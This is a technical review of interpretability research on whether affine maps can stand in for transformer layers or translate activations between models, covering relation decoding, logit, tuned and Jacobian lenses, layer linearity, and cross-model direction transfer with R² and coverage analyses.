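Steering edits leave the model's later layers running as usual, but researchers can also replace those layers with an affine map. If the model's predictions hardly change, the replaced computation must be close to affine, at least for the inputs tested. This is stronger evidence for a single global map when more inputs share the same replacement.

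### One map for each relation

When a language model reads "Miles Davis plays the", the middle-layer activation of "Davis" already contains facts about the musician, and the later layers have to pick out the instrument. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether an affine map could do this. Let s be the middle-layer activation of the last token in the subject's name, and let F(s) be the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". Near a known subject s₁,

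F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁),

where J₁ is the Jacobian of F at s₁. Hernandez and colleagues averaged this approximation over eight subjects of the same relation, such as eight musicians and their instruments:

W = mean of Jᵢ, b = mean of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ, F(s) ≈ βWs + b.

The averaged Jacobian underestimates the size of the change, and the number β corrects for this. For GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, β was 2.25. The resulting map is called a linear relational embedding.

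The main score is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same most likely next token. The tests covered 47 relations and counted only facts that the model got right. In 48% of the relations, the map was faithful for more than half of the subjects. But for companies and their chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J correctly named the executives of 69 companies.

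Adding a constant vector to s did worse than the full map, so these relations need a matrix. A linear regression on the same eight examples also did worse, but eight pairs of activations cannot determine a matrix with thousands of rows and columns, while each Jacobian gives a whole matrix of slopes. The comparison therefore shows that Jacobians work better with few examples, and a regression with far more data might do better.

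Faithfulness is more lenient than R². Doubling every predicted activation would leave the ranking of tokens unchanged, but would lower a perfect R² from 1 to 0 if the activations had mean zero. Faithfulness also counts only the first token of the answer. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that the open model OLMo-3-7B begins its answer about where a person studied with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can match those 54 answers without identifying any of the universities.

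Each relation needs its own map, with a different W or b. GPT-J reads from left to right, so "Davis" has the same activation whether the text continues with "plays the", which calls for an instrument, or "was born in", which calls for a place. Any function of that activation alone, affine or not, would return the same output in both cases. A linear relational embedding is therefore an average map for the subjects of one relation.

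The map can also fail when the context changes but the relation stays the same. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the sentence again. The model gave the true answer 2% of the time. The affine map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases. The map is therefore useful for finding out what the model has stored about England, but it was wrong as a replacement for the model's computation in those cases, because it gave "London" where the model gave "Oslo".

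Hernandez and colleagues also used the map in reverse to change the model's answers. Suppose o is the final activation for Miles Davis and o′ is the one for a guitarist. If the map is accurate and β is 1, the edit

Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

should make the model answer "guitar". W⁺ is a pseudoinverse of W that ignores its weakest directions. The success rate of such edits, called causality, was higher than faithfulness for almost all relations. One possible reason is that the constant b cancels from the difference between two outputs, so an error in b does no harm. The edit also leaves the later layers in place, and they may correct small errors.

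How well the map works also depends on its starting layer. For athletes and their sports, the map worked when it started from layers 7 to 17, then failed abruptly at later layers. When the researchers removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the answer came directly after the name, faithfulness kept improving in later layers. They suggest that late layers discard facts about a word to predict the next one. In the original prompt, the next word after the name is "plays", so the sport is no longer needed at that position.

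### What the matrix and the constant contribute

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita tested the matrix without the constant on 14 relations between word forms, such as a noun and its plural, and on other relations, such as a thing and its colour. In GPT-J, the matrix alone was faithful for 90% of the word-form examples and the full affine map for 95%. On the other relations, the scores were 40% and 61%. These figures use the best of several starting layers.

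The contrast was sharper in Llama-7b. On plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the affine map 68%. On colours, they scored 19% and 70%, while adding only a constant scored 45%. The constant probably helps more with colours because few colours are common, so favouring colour words already narrows the choice greatly, whereas a plural depends closely on the original word.

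Rohweder and colleagues paired relations that have the same subjects and combined the constant from one with the term βWs from the other. They also tried a matrix computed from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with the subject's name in the gap. The table shows how many correct answers each combination gave in OLMo-3-7B.

| Relation | Subjects | Own matrix | Paired relation's matrix | Neutral matrix | Constant alone |
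|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city of a country | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position of an athlete | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport of an athlete | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The paired relation's matrix worked almost as well as the relation's own in three of the four rows. The choice of relation therefore depends in large part on the constant, while the matrix supplies information about the subject that both relations can use. Similarly, in the case described earlier, one matrix predicts how activations change, but each kind of text needs its own constant.

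This may not hold for all relations. A capital and a largest city are both cities, and an athlete's position largely determines the sport, so these pairs should have more in common than most. The neutral matrix also did much worse on cities than on sports, which suggests that even relations with the same kind of subject do not all share one matrix.

### Frequent facts and prominent answers

How often facts appeared in a model's training data may explain why only some relations have a good affine map. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025) counted how often the subject and object of a fact appeared in the same training sequence. The study mainly used the OLMo models, whose training data is public, and tested versions of each model saved at eight stages of training.

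The average count for a relation correlated with causality at 0.82. Merullo and colleagues preferred causality to faithfulness because a poorly trained model may predict the same token for nearly every subject, making high faithfulness easy to achieve. Causality averaged more than 0.9 once the subject and object had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. Relations that reached the threshold early in training tended to have good maps early too.

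Lee and colleagues list this as the only paper in their survey that analyses when the linear representation hypothesis holds. Its results help explain why experiments on capitals and languages can make models look more linear than they are, since such facts appear very often in training data. Models can look less linear on rare facts, even when they answer correctly. When given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality for this relation was only 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average.

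Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link with frequency in OLMo-3-7B, where co-occurrence correlated with faithfulness at 0.46. The two studies used different models, scores and types of correlation, so their results do not directly conflict. A better predictor of faithfulness was how prominently the subject's activation already contained the answer. To measure this, they averaged Jacobians for entities of the same type, such as countries, in the neutral prompt. They then multiplied the resulting matrix by a subject's activation, without specifying the relation, and recorded how highly the model's answer ranked.

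The main version of this score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 across 28 relations. Capitals ranked high and had a faithfulness of 87.5%, while fathers ranked low and had 7.5%. Frequency and prominence may be parts of one explanation, since training on text where "France" often appears near "Paris" could lead a model to store "Paris" prominently with "France". But both studies report correlations, and neither changed the training data to test the cause.

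The result was less clear in other models, where the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. In Qwen3-8B, reading the activation directly, without a Jacobian, predicted faithfulness better. The number of possible answers also affects faithfulness. The map for the gender of a name was more faithful than its prominence score would suggest, probably because there are only two possible answers, while the map for fathers was less faithful than its score would suggest. These exceptions are another reason not to treat faithfulness as a measure of how flat the latent space is.

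### Lenses from a middle layer to the output

A lens turns a middle-layer activation into a ranking of possible next tokens. Unlike a linear relational embedding, it uses the same map for all text at a given layer. The final activation is the current one plus the updates from all later layers,

h_final = h + F₁ + F₂ + …,

and each lens replaces those updates in a different way before applying the model's own output layer.

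| Lens | Replacement for h_final | How researchers choose the map |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h | They leave the activation as it is |
| Tuned lens | Ah + b | They train A and b to match the model's final probabilities |
| Jacobian lens (J-lens) | Jh | They average the Jacobian over many texts and positions |

The logit lens sets all later updates to zero. This works fairly well for GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it fails for several other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read. It can also systematically favour some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, at most layers.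 For comparison, the average predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

The tuned lens adds a constant b because later updates need not average to zero. It also uses a matrix A to convert each layer's coordinates to those of the last layer, because activations spread out in different directions at different layers. Training minimises the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's. Belrose and colleagues tested models with up to 20 billion parameters and found that the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens throughout.

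A tuned lens trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was larger between layers whose activations had different covariances. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B also worked well on Vicuna-13B, a further-trained version of the same model, so a lens can remain useful after moderate changes to the model.

These results show that one affine map per layer can predict a model's output on ordinary text better than no map. They do not give an R² for the final activation, and some of the improvement may have little to do with the input. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) trained a tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that its matrix barely differed from the identity in the first third of the network. In those layers, its advantage over the logit lens came from b, which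 is the same for every input and reflects which tokens are common overall. The tuned lens captured almost nothing about the computation it replaced there.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed the J-lens to find words that a model is ready to say, even if it never says them. For each layer, they computed

J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)],

where h(t) is the activation at position t, and h_final(t′) is the final activation at the same or a later position t′. The average E runs over pairs of positions in 1,000 text sequences. Multiplying J by an activation estimates the effect that activation would usually have on the model's present and future words.

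Tests of the J-lens used questions in which the model had to work out an intermediate word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. In one case, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars" and finally the answer "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" only in later layers. Across six sets of such questions, the J-lens found the intermediate words more reliably than either of the other lenses.

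Editing the J-lens directions also had larger effects than editing those from the other lenses. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. The J-lens therefore finds directions that the model uses, as well as words that a reader can recognise.

However, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. This is partly by design, since its average includes effects on many later positions, whereas the tuned lens is trained only to predict the next token. The result still matters for the argument about a global affine map because the J-lens comes closest to replacing all local Jacobians with one matrix. That matrix is a poor replacement for the remaining layers, even though it works well for reading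 concepts.

Another of their experiments is relevant to the difference between what varies most in the activations and what most affects the output. They split each concept's vector into a combination of up to 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part contained only 6% to 7% of the vector's squared length. They then changed each part separately, by the same amount, in a test where the model had to name an item it had thought of. Changing the J-lens part moved the intended word into the model's top five predictions in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

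An affine map could therefore explain over 90% of the variance in such vectors and still miss the part that determines which words the model outputs. This contrast is partly expected, because the researchers chose J-lens directions for their effect on words. The rest of each vector may matter more for other tasks, such as parsing a sentence.

Most of these results come from large Claude models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method in GPT-2, which is much smaller. However, the method has also given informative results outside Claude, in open models with three to eight billion parameters, including those in the tangent-space study described earlier.

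### What averaging discards

The Jacobian for one input can be written as Jᵢ = J + Dᵢ, where J is the average and Dᵢ is the difference for that input. A small change δ in the activation then changes the final activation by about

Jᵢδ = Jδ + Dᵢδ.

The J-lens keeps the first term and drops the second. The Dᵢ average to zero over all inputs, but they may be large for every input. Suppose a step along one direction raises the logit of "A" by 5 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 5 in the other half, while a step along another direction always raises it by 1. The averaged Jacobian gives the first direction an effect of 0 and the second an effect of 1, although the first changes the logit five times as much in every context.

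*An Exploration of the J-lens* describes the same selection in terms of directions. The average favours those that consistently produce nearly the same change in the output over those whose effects vary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues want this selection because they are looking for what an activation generally disposes the model to say. Finding out how one particular activation affects one particular answer also requires Dᵢ.

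With Jacobians averaged over only ten sequences, the J-lens was already better than the other two at finding intermediate words, and using 1,000 sequences improved it only modestly. This shows that different samples of text give a similarly useful average, but the Jacobians within each sample may not resemble that average. For example, if effects of 5 and −5 were equally common, the average would be stable at zero.

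The J-lens has no constant term either, so it discards the average output for a given kind of prompt. In the experiments on relations, the constant distinguished a country's capital from its largest city. Any lens that uses only one token's activation also omits what later layers would have added from other tokens through attention. A more flexible map cannot recover that information if it is missing from the activation.

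### An exact matrix for every input

The averages above let many inputs share a map but reduce accuracy on individual inputs. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* instead computes a separate set of matrices for each input sequence, with one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's vector and adding the results reproduces the model's predicted final activation with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, about the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The paper demonstrates this for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

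The method relies on each operation in these models being expressible as A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. For example, the function xσ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is common in the MLPs of recent models. At x = 2, σ(x) is about 0.881. Freezing it at that value gives the linear function 0.881x, which at x = 2 gives 1.762, exactly the same output as the original function. The method also freezes the attention weights and the scaling factors in normalisation, then differentiates the model with all of these factors held fixed to get the "detached" Jacobian.

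At x = −2, the correct output is −0.238, but the frozen function gives −1.762, so the matrix has to be recomputed for every input. The paper calls the model "pointwise linear" rather than piecewise linear. A piecewise linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, keeps the same matrix throughout a region, but this model's matrix generally changes whenever the input does.

The detached Jacobian need not be an accurate local map either, because it reproduces the output at a single point but can have the wrong slope there. The true slope of xσ(x) at x = 2 is about 1.091, because σ(x) also rises with x. If x increases from 2 to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, but the frozen function predicts 0.088. The ordinary Jacobian describes small changes correctly, within the error bound given earlier.

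Exactness at one point is also easy to achieve in principle, since for any nonzero vector and any target vector, some matrix maps the first to the second. The detached Jacobian is more informative than an arbitrary matrix because it comes from the model's own weights and shows how each token contributed to the prediction, given the attention weights and other factors the model computed. But the nonlinear part of the computation remains in how A(x) depends on x, and the method finds A(x) by running the full model.

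### Successive layers and the residual stream

The strongest-sounding claim for a global map concerns adjacent layers. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, collected activations from two successive layers as the rows of matrices X and Y. They subtracted the means, scaled both matrices to length one, and computed

score = 1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖².

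Because Y has length one, the score is the R² of the best affine map, measured on the same activations used to fit it. Scores were close to 1 in all the models tested, including versions of GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM, with a reported typical value of 0.99.

The residual stream explains much of this result, because the identity matrix already predicts the next activation well when a layer's update is small. Suppose the update were noise unrelated to h, with a tenth of h's standard deviation. The next activation would have 1.01 times the variance of h, and the identity would leave only 0.01 times the variance of h unexplained. The R² would be about 0.99, even though none of the layer's update could be predicted from h, linearly or otherwise.

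Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found that the updates were small compared with the residual stream, and that the score fell markedly when they predicted only the update. An earlier study of BERT, *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022), fitted linear maps to the contribution of the MLPs, using almost 900,000 tokens. The maps explained a substantial part of the variance, 40% to 70% depending on the layer, but far less than 99%.

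Affine maps can fit well between neighbouring layers but poorly across the whole network. Suppose that each of 32 layers adds 0.1u to the activation, where u has the same variance as the first activation h and is uncorrelated with it. Each layer's activation predicts the next with an R² of at least 0.99. After 32 layers, though, the activation is h + 3.2u, and the best affine map from h has an R² of 1/(1 + 3.2²), or about 0.09. If every layer instead added independent noise of the same size, the R² between neighbouring layers would still be at least 0.99, but the R² across all 32 layers would be 1/(1 + 32 × 0.1²), or about 0.76.

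An average over tokens can also hide rare but important failures. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that a linear map in OPT-1.3B worked much worse on a few tokens than on most. They suggest that rare features on such tokens may strongly influence the model's behaviour, but they did not establish this.

The better evidence comes from experiments that removed some of the most linear layers, or replaced them with linear maps, without much loss of performance. Linear replacements with further training did less damage than removal alone. This supports a global map for selected layers, since the model still worked on varied text. It does not extend to all layers at once, because a network made only of such maps would be a single affine map and could not compute the products and comparisons described earlier.

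Training can also make activations more alike without making the layers' computation more linear. When Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models to keep successive activations pointing in similar directions, the layers' updates became less linear. They suggest that the layers may have compensated with more nonlinear processing in the small changes that remained.

### How much each map can replace

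An affine map that covers all text seems to work well only when it replaces little computation, or when the test measures only part of the result. The maps that are more accurate at replacing many layers cover a narrower set of inputs.

| Map | Inputs that share it | Kind of map it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Detached Jacobian | One sequence | An exact description at one point, which may be wrong even for small changes |
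| Linear relational embedding | Subjects of one relation | An average map for about half of the relations tested, judged by the first token of the answer |
| Jacobian lens | All text at one layer | An average map that is good for reading concepts but poor for predicting the next token |
| Tuned lens | All text at one layer | A global map to approximate next-token probabilities, which improves towards the last layer |
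| Linear map to the next layer | All text at one layer | A global map across one layer, largely because the layer changes so little |

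## Evidence from affine maps fitted between models

An affine map between two models has to translate one model's activation for a text into the other's. Researchers test whether a single map can do this for every text by fitting it on some prompts and checking its predictions on others.

### How researchers fit and score a map

Researchers run the same prompts through both models and save one activation per prompt from each, usually that of the last token. The source model's activations form the rows of a matrix X, and the target model's form the rows of Y. Armstrong and colleagues, whose two 2026 studies provide most of the evidence here, first scale every activation to length one, so that the map does not have to account for differences in overall size. They then subtract the means μ_X and μ_Y to get X_c and Y_c, and use ridge regression, as in the probes for latitude. The solution is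 now a matrix, W = (X_cᵀX_c + λI)⁻¹X_cᵀY_c, where λ is the penalty on large weights. The resulting affine map takes a new source activation x, written as a row, to the predicted target activation μ_Y + (x − μ_X)W.

The penalty λ matters because W can have millions of entries but is fitted on only hundreds or thousands of prompts. One way to choose λ is to predict each prompt from a map fitted on all the others and keep the λ with the smallest error. This doesn't require refitting the map for each prompt, because dividing a prompt's ordinary error by 1 − H gives the same error, where H measures how strongly that prompt influences its own prediction.

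The score on held-out prompts is

R² = 1 − Σ‖yᵢ − M(xᵢ)‖² / Σ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²,

where M is the map and ȳ is the target model's mean activation over the test prompts. If the test prompts are all of one kind, ȳ is the mean for that kind, and a map fitted on other text has no way of knowing it. Suppose a map ignores its input and always predicts a point two standard deviations from ȳ. Its squared error is the variance plus four times the variance, so R² is −4. A map that tracked every difference between the prompts perfectly, but was off by the same constant, would still score −3. A strongly negative R² can therefore come from a wrong constant alone.

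### Twenty pairs and two kinds of question

In their first study, from March 2026, Armstrong and colleagues paired five "teacher" models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with four "student" models of 1 to 3.8 billion. They fitted maps from teacher to student on TruthfulQA (questions about facts and common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). They took activations at four depths in each model, giving 16 combinations of depths per pair.

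The fit depended heavily on the layers. On TruthfulQA, the mean R² over all pairs and combinations was about 0.50, and each pair's best combination reached 0.62 to 0.68. With both models at 75% depth, the mean was only 0.343. For GSM8K the study gives a general figure of about 0.40, without naming the depths, and 0.256 at 75% depth. The controls are also from 75% depth:

| Map | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
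|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.343 | 0.256 |
| Ridge regression on shuffled pairs | −0.274 | −0.218 |
| Pure rotation | −0.557 | −1.290 |

The fit disappeared after shuffling, which matches each teacher activation with the student's activation for a different question, so the original map must have used information about individual questions. The rotation, which had no constant or scaling factor, did worse than the shuffled map. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the models' spaces are compatible under affine maps but not under rotations.

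They also tested whether mapped activations could correct the student. For questions that only the teacher had answered correctly, they blended the mapped activation ĥ into the student's own:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αĥ.

The best setting for each pair corrected 25.2% of these answers on TruthfulQA and 25.5% on GSM8K, averaged over the pairs. Each setting was chosen from 128 combinations of layers and strengths by its results on the same questions, and the study did not compare the map with a random or shuffled vector. The figures therefore probably overstate what the map contributed.

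A better fit did not bring more corrections (the correlation between R² and the correction rate was −0.07). This is unsurprising, since the answer may depend on directions with little variance. The pairs' best R² values also differed by only about 0.06, which may be too little to reveal a correlation.

At 75% depth, the maps did not transfer between the two kinds of question. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had a mean R² of −3.83 on GSM8K, and maps fitted on GSM8K had a mean R² of −1.73 on TruthfulQA. R² was below zero for every pair of models in both directions. Armstrong and colleagues took this as strong evidence that different kinds of reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces, and concluded that each kind needs its own map.

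A simpler explanation may be that the maps fitted on TruthfulQA predicted roughly the same point, near the student's TruthfulQA mean, for every GSM8K arithmetic problem. R² on GSM8K would then be about −d²/v, where d is the distance between the student's means for the two kinds of question and v is the variance of its GSM8K activations. Neither d nor v depends on the teacher, and the scores hardly varied with it. They ranged from −7.87 to −8.17 across the five teachers when the student was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from −1.81 to −1.93 when it was Phi-3-mini. Maps fitted on GSM8K failed less badly on TruthfulQA. This would follow if activations vary more on TruthfulQA, whose questions cover many subjects, than on arithmetic problems.

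### One map for nine domains

The second study, *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, November 2026), tested the domain problem directly. It fitted maps for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts came from nine domains, including arithmetic, programming, law and questions in Spanish, with 600 prompts per domain for fitting and 200 for testing. The table gives the mean R² when both activations come from the same relative depth.

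| Map | 25% depth | 50% | 75% | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domain, tested on the same domain | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| One domain, tested on the other eight | −1.82 | −1.94 | −1.53 | −1.65 |
| All nine domains, 5,400 prompts | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| All nine domains, 600 prompts in total | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| All nine domains, 600 prompts, shuffled pairs | −1.67 | −1.44 | −1.07 | −1.18 |
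| Nonlinear kernel map, 5,400 prompts | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Halfway through the models' layers, a map fitted on one domain had an R² of 0.48 within that domain and −1.94 outside it. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA and tested on GSM8K had an R² of −3.82, almost exactly reproducing the earlier collapse. But a single map fitted on all nine domains reached 0.47, nearly as high as separate maps for each domain. The largest loss in any domain was 0.12, for programming.

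The shuffled maps, which could not have learned anything about individual prompts, scored −1.44. A score of −1.94 outside a map's own domain is therefore not much worse than the score of a map with no useful information.

Even if the domains occupied orthogonal subspaces, they would not need separate maps. Suppose activations vary only along the first axis in one domain and only along the second in another. A map fitted on the first domain has no data about the second axis, so ridge regression sets the slope along that axis to zero, and the map fails in the second domain. A map fitted on both domains learns both slopes without interference. Separate maps would be necessary if the domains needed different slopes along the same axis, but then the joint map should have done clearly worse than the specialised ones. The failures in the March study show that data from one domain was not enough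 to determine a global map, but such a map could still exist.

Part of the older reading still holds. With 600 prompts spread over nine domains, the joint map scored 0.27, and it needed nine times as many prompts to match the specialised maps. A map fitted on eight domains scored −0.62 on the ninth. Prompts from one domain therefore do little to improve a map's fit on another, as we would expect if domains vary largely or entirely along different directions.

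Even the best joint map leaves much of the variance unexplained, and the fit worsens towards the output. These results are consistent with the identifiability theorems, because the 11 models do not have identical next-word probabilities and R² also depends on parts of the vectors that do not affect the predictions. Armstrong and colleagues cite Gorbett and Jana (2026), where an affine map between final activations preserved much of the models' behaviour, so a map can be useful even when its R² at the last layer is modest.

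### Would a curved or local map do better?

The missing variance could mean that the true correspondence is curved. The kernel map in the table tests this. Its prediction is

M(x) = μ_Y + Σ aᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where the xᵢ are the training activations and the aᵢ are fitted vectors. Each training prompt contributes most to predictions near it, so the map can bend from place to place. It improved R² by only about 0.05, rising to 0.07 at the last block. Scaling activations to length one places them on a sphere, which is itself curved, but the kernel map's advantage was the same on unscaled activations.

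The second test used local maps. A researcher can compute a Jacobian from the layers of a single model, but no such computation links two models, so a local map between them has to be fitted to nearby data. For each test prompt, Armstrong and colleagues fitted a linear map to only the nearest training prompts. They compared the normalised prediction error of the local and global maps for 20 pairs. With 25 to 400 neighbours, the local maps predicted worse than the global one. With 800 to 1,600, they matched it or reduced the error by at most 0.02.

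A single affine map is enough in practice for anyone with a few thousand prompts, since neither alternative gains much over it. The small gains are weaker evidence that the correspondence is flat, because a local map is fitted to less data, which makes its slopes less certain even when it describes the geometry better. The activations had an estimated intrinsic dimension of 18 to 24, so 25 neighbours are barely enough to determine the slopes and leave almost no data to average out noise.

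Neighbourhoods do carry extra information. Halfway through the models, maps fitted to the 400 nearest prompts had an error of 0.285, compared with 0.403 for maps fitted to 400 random prompts. The global map, fitted to all the data, had an error of 0.273. The local maps came close with less than a tenth of the prompts, and might become more accurate than the global map if there were many more. The test would also miss curvature on a finer scale than these neighbourhoods.

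Some of the unexplained variance is probably due to a lack of data rather than to curvature, since increasing the number of prompts from 600 to 5,400 raised the joint map's R² from 0.27 to 0.47. Some may come from information in the target model that is absent from the source model, which no map could predict.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Researchers often want to reuse one direction rather than predict whole activations. When the direction is the difference between two average activations in the source model, δ = x̄_A − x̄_B, the affine map's constant term cancels, so the corresponding direction in the target model is δW, where W is the map's matrix. Armstrong and colleagues transferred three kinds of direction: a refusal direction, which makes the target model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations; a correctness direction, which ranks the possible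 answers to a multiple-choice question; and a sentiment probe, which separates positive from negative reviews.

They measured success as recovery,

(E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀),

where E is the refusal rate or the accuracy, E₀ is its value without any direction, and E_own is its value with a direction built in the target from labelled examples. For sentiment, the table gives plain accuracy, which was 89.5% for the target's own probe and would be 50% by chance. ARC is a set of science questions.

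| Prompts used to fit the map | Adding refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the direction reads | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| GSM8K only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

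Only a few prompts had to be added, and they needed no labels. For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions brought the average to 102%. Random source directions carried through the first map recovered nothing, so simply disturbing the target does not explain the effect.

The ARC score in the first row is low even though the ordinary prompts used to fit the map included 600 ARC questions. Those prompts contained only questions, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer. The map needed to be fitted on text in that format, not just on questions from the same domain.

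The last row helps explain the collapse across domains. The constant has almost no effect when mapping a direction, so the GSM8K map's failure here means that its slopes were wrong as well as its constant.

A map with an R² below 0.5 can transfer a direction almost perfectly, partly because the direction is computed from averages. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages, each over 128 prompts. If the part of the activation that the map misses varies independently from prompt to prompt, averaging cuts its variance by a factor of 128. R² is computed on single activations, so these errors are not averaged out. Successful transfer of a direction is therefore poor evidence that the map predicts whole activations well.

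Fit does correlate with recovery if researchers measure it on the prompts that define the direction. The rank correlation between R² on those prompts and recovery was 0.74 for refusal and 0.67 for both tests of correctness, whereas the correlation in the March study was near zero.

### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues derive a score that estimates in advance whether a map's data are adequate for a given direction. Suppose the target's activations really are an affine function of the source's, apart from noise with mean zero:

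y = xA + b + ε.

Substituting this into the ridge solution shows that, on average over the noise, W = SA, where

S = (X_cᵀX_c + λI)⁻¹X_cᵀX_c.

The carried direction is then δSA. The target's own direction is δA, so the error is δ(I − S)A.

To see what S does, take a direction in which the training activations have total squared variation s (an eigenvector of X_cᵀX_c with eigenvalue s). S multiplies the part of δ along it by s/(s + λ), and I − S multiplies that part by λ/(s + λ). Well-covered directions pass through S almost unchanged, and directions in which the training data never vary vanish. The coverage score is the share of the direction's length that remains:

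c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖.

Because s² + λ² is never more than (s + λ)², the squared lengths of the kept and lost parts add up to at most ‖δ‖². The lost part is therefore no longer than ‖δ‖√(1 − c²). Multiplying by A can stretch it by at most ‖A‖, the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. If θ is the angle between the expected carried direction and the target's own, it follows that

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), with κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖.

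The factor κ is at least 1. It is large when A shrinks this particular direction much more than others.

For example, let λ = 1 and δ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the training activations have s = 99 along the first axis and do not vary along the second. Then δS = (0.594, 0) and c is about 0.59. If A is the identity, the carried direction points along the first axis, 53 degrees away from the correct direction. If new prompts raise s to 99 along the second axis as well, δS becomes (0.594, 0.792), c rises to 0.99, and the angle falls to zero.

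Calculating c requires no labels from the target model. Across all pairs, maps and repetitions, the rank correlation between c and recovery was between 0.67 and 0.71 for refusal and correctness, and 0.45 for sentiment. For adding refusal, maps with c of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and maps with c below 0.8 recovered 4%.

These thresholds apply only to refusal. On TruthfulQA, the ordinary questions gave an average c of 0.64 but a recovery of 77%. Even for refusal, the low group probably consists mostly of GSM8K maps, whose average c was 0.46. Every other kind of map averaged 0.88 or more, so there is little evidence about values of c in between. The bound can also be loose. With κ = 3 and c = 0.95, it allows an angle of about 70 degrees.

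For a fixed set of prompts, c did not predict which pairs of models would do well at refusal (rank correlation −0.05). The score c measures whether the data determine the map in the relevant direction. Its derivation assumes that an affine correspondence exists in that direction, so a high score cannot confirm that one does.

### Other transfers between related models

An earlier proposal gave such a correspondence a name and a theory. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, suggest that an affine map connects the activations of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. In their picture, every text has a vector u in a universal space, and each model keeps a lower-dimensional view of it:

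h = Pu + b and h′ = P′u + b′.

The proposed matrix P′P⁺ is meant to recover u from h and then apply the second model's view of u. But h has fewer dimensions than u, so P⁺ generally cannot recover all of u. If the first model stores (u₁, u₂) and the second stores (u₂, u₃), no map from the first to the second can recover u₃. An exact map is possible only if the first model keeps everything that the second one does, which is a version of the earlier condition MC = D.

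Their evidence from sparse autoencoders is weaker than it looks. They fitted a linear map from 16,384 feature directions in Gemma-2-9B to 16,384 in Gemma-2-2B, and considered the total error of about 114 small. If each direction has length one, as is common in sparse autoencoders, the size of the whole target matrix is √16,384 = 128. The directions in the larger model have 3,584 coordinates, so even for unrelated directions the best linear map would leave an error of about

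128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113.

The result is then no better than chance. Random matrices gave much larger errors in the comparison, but perhaps only because the random vectors were longer.

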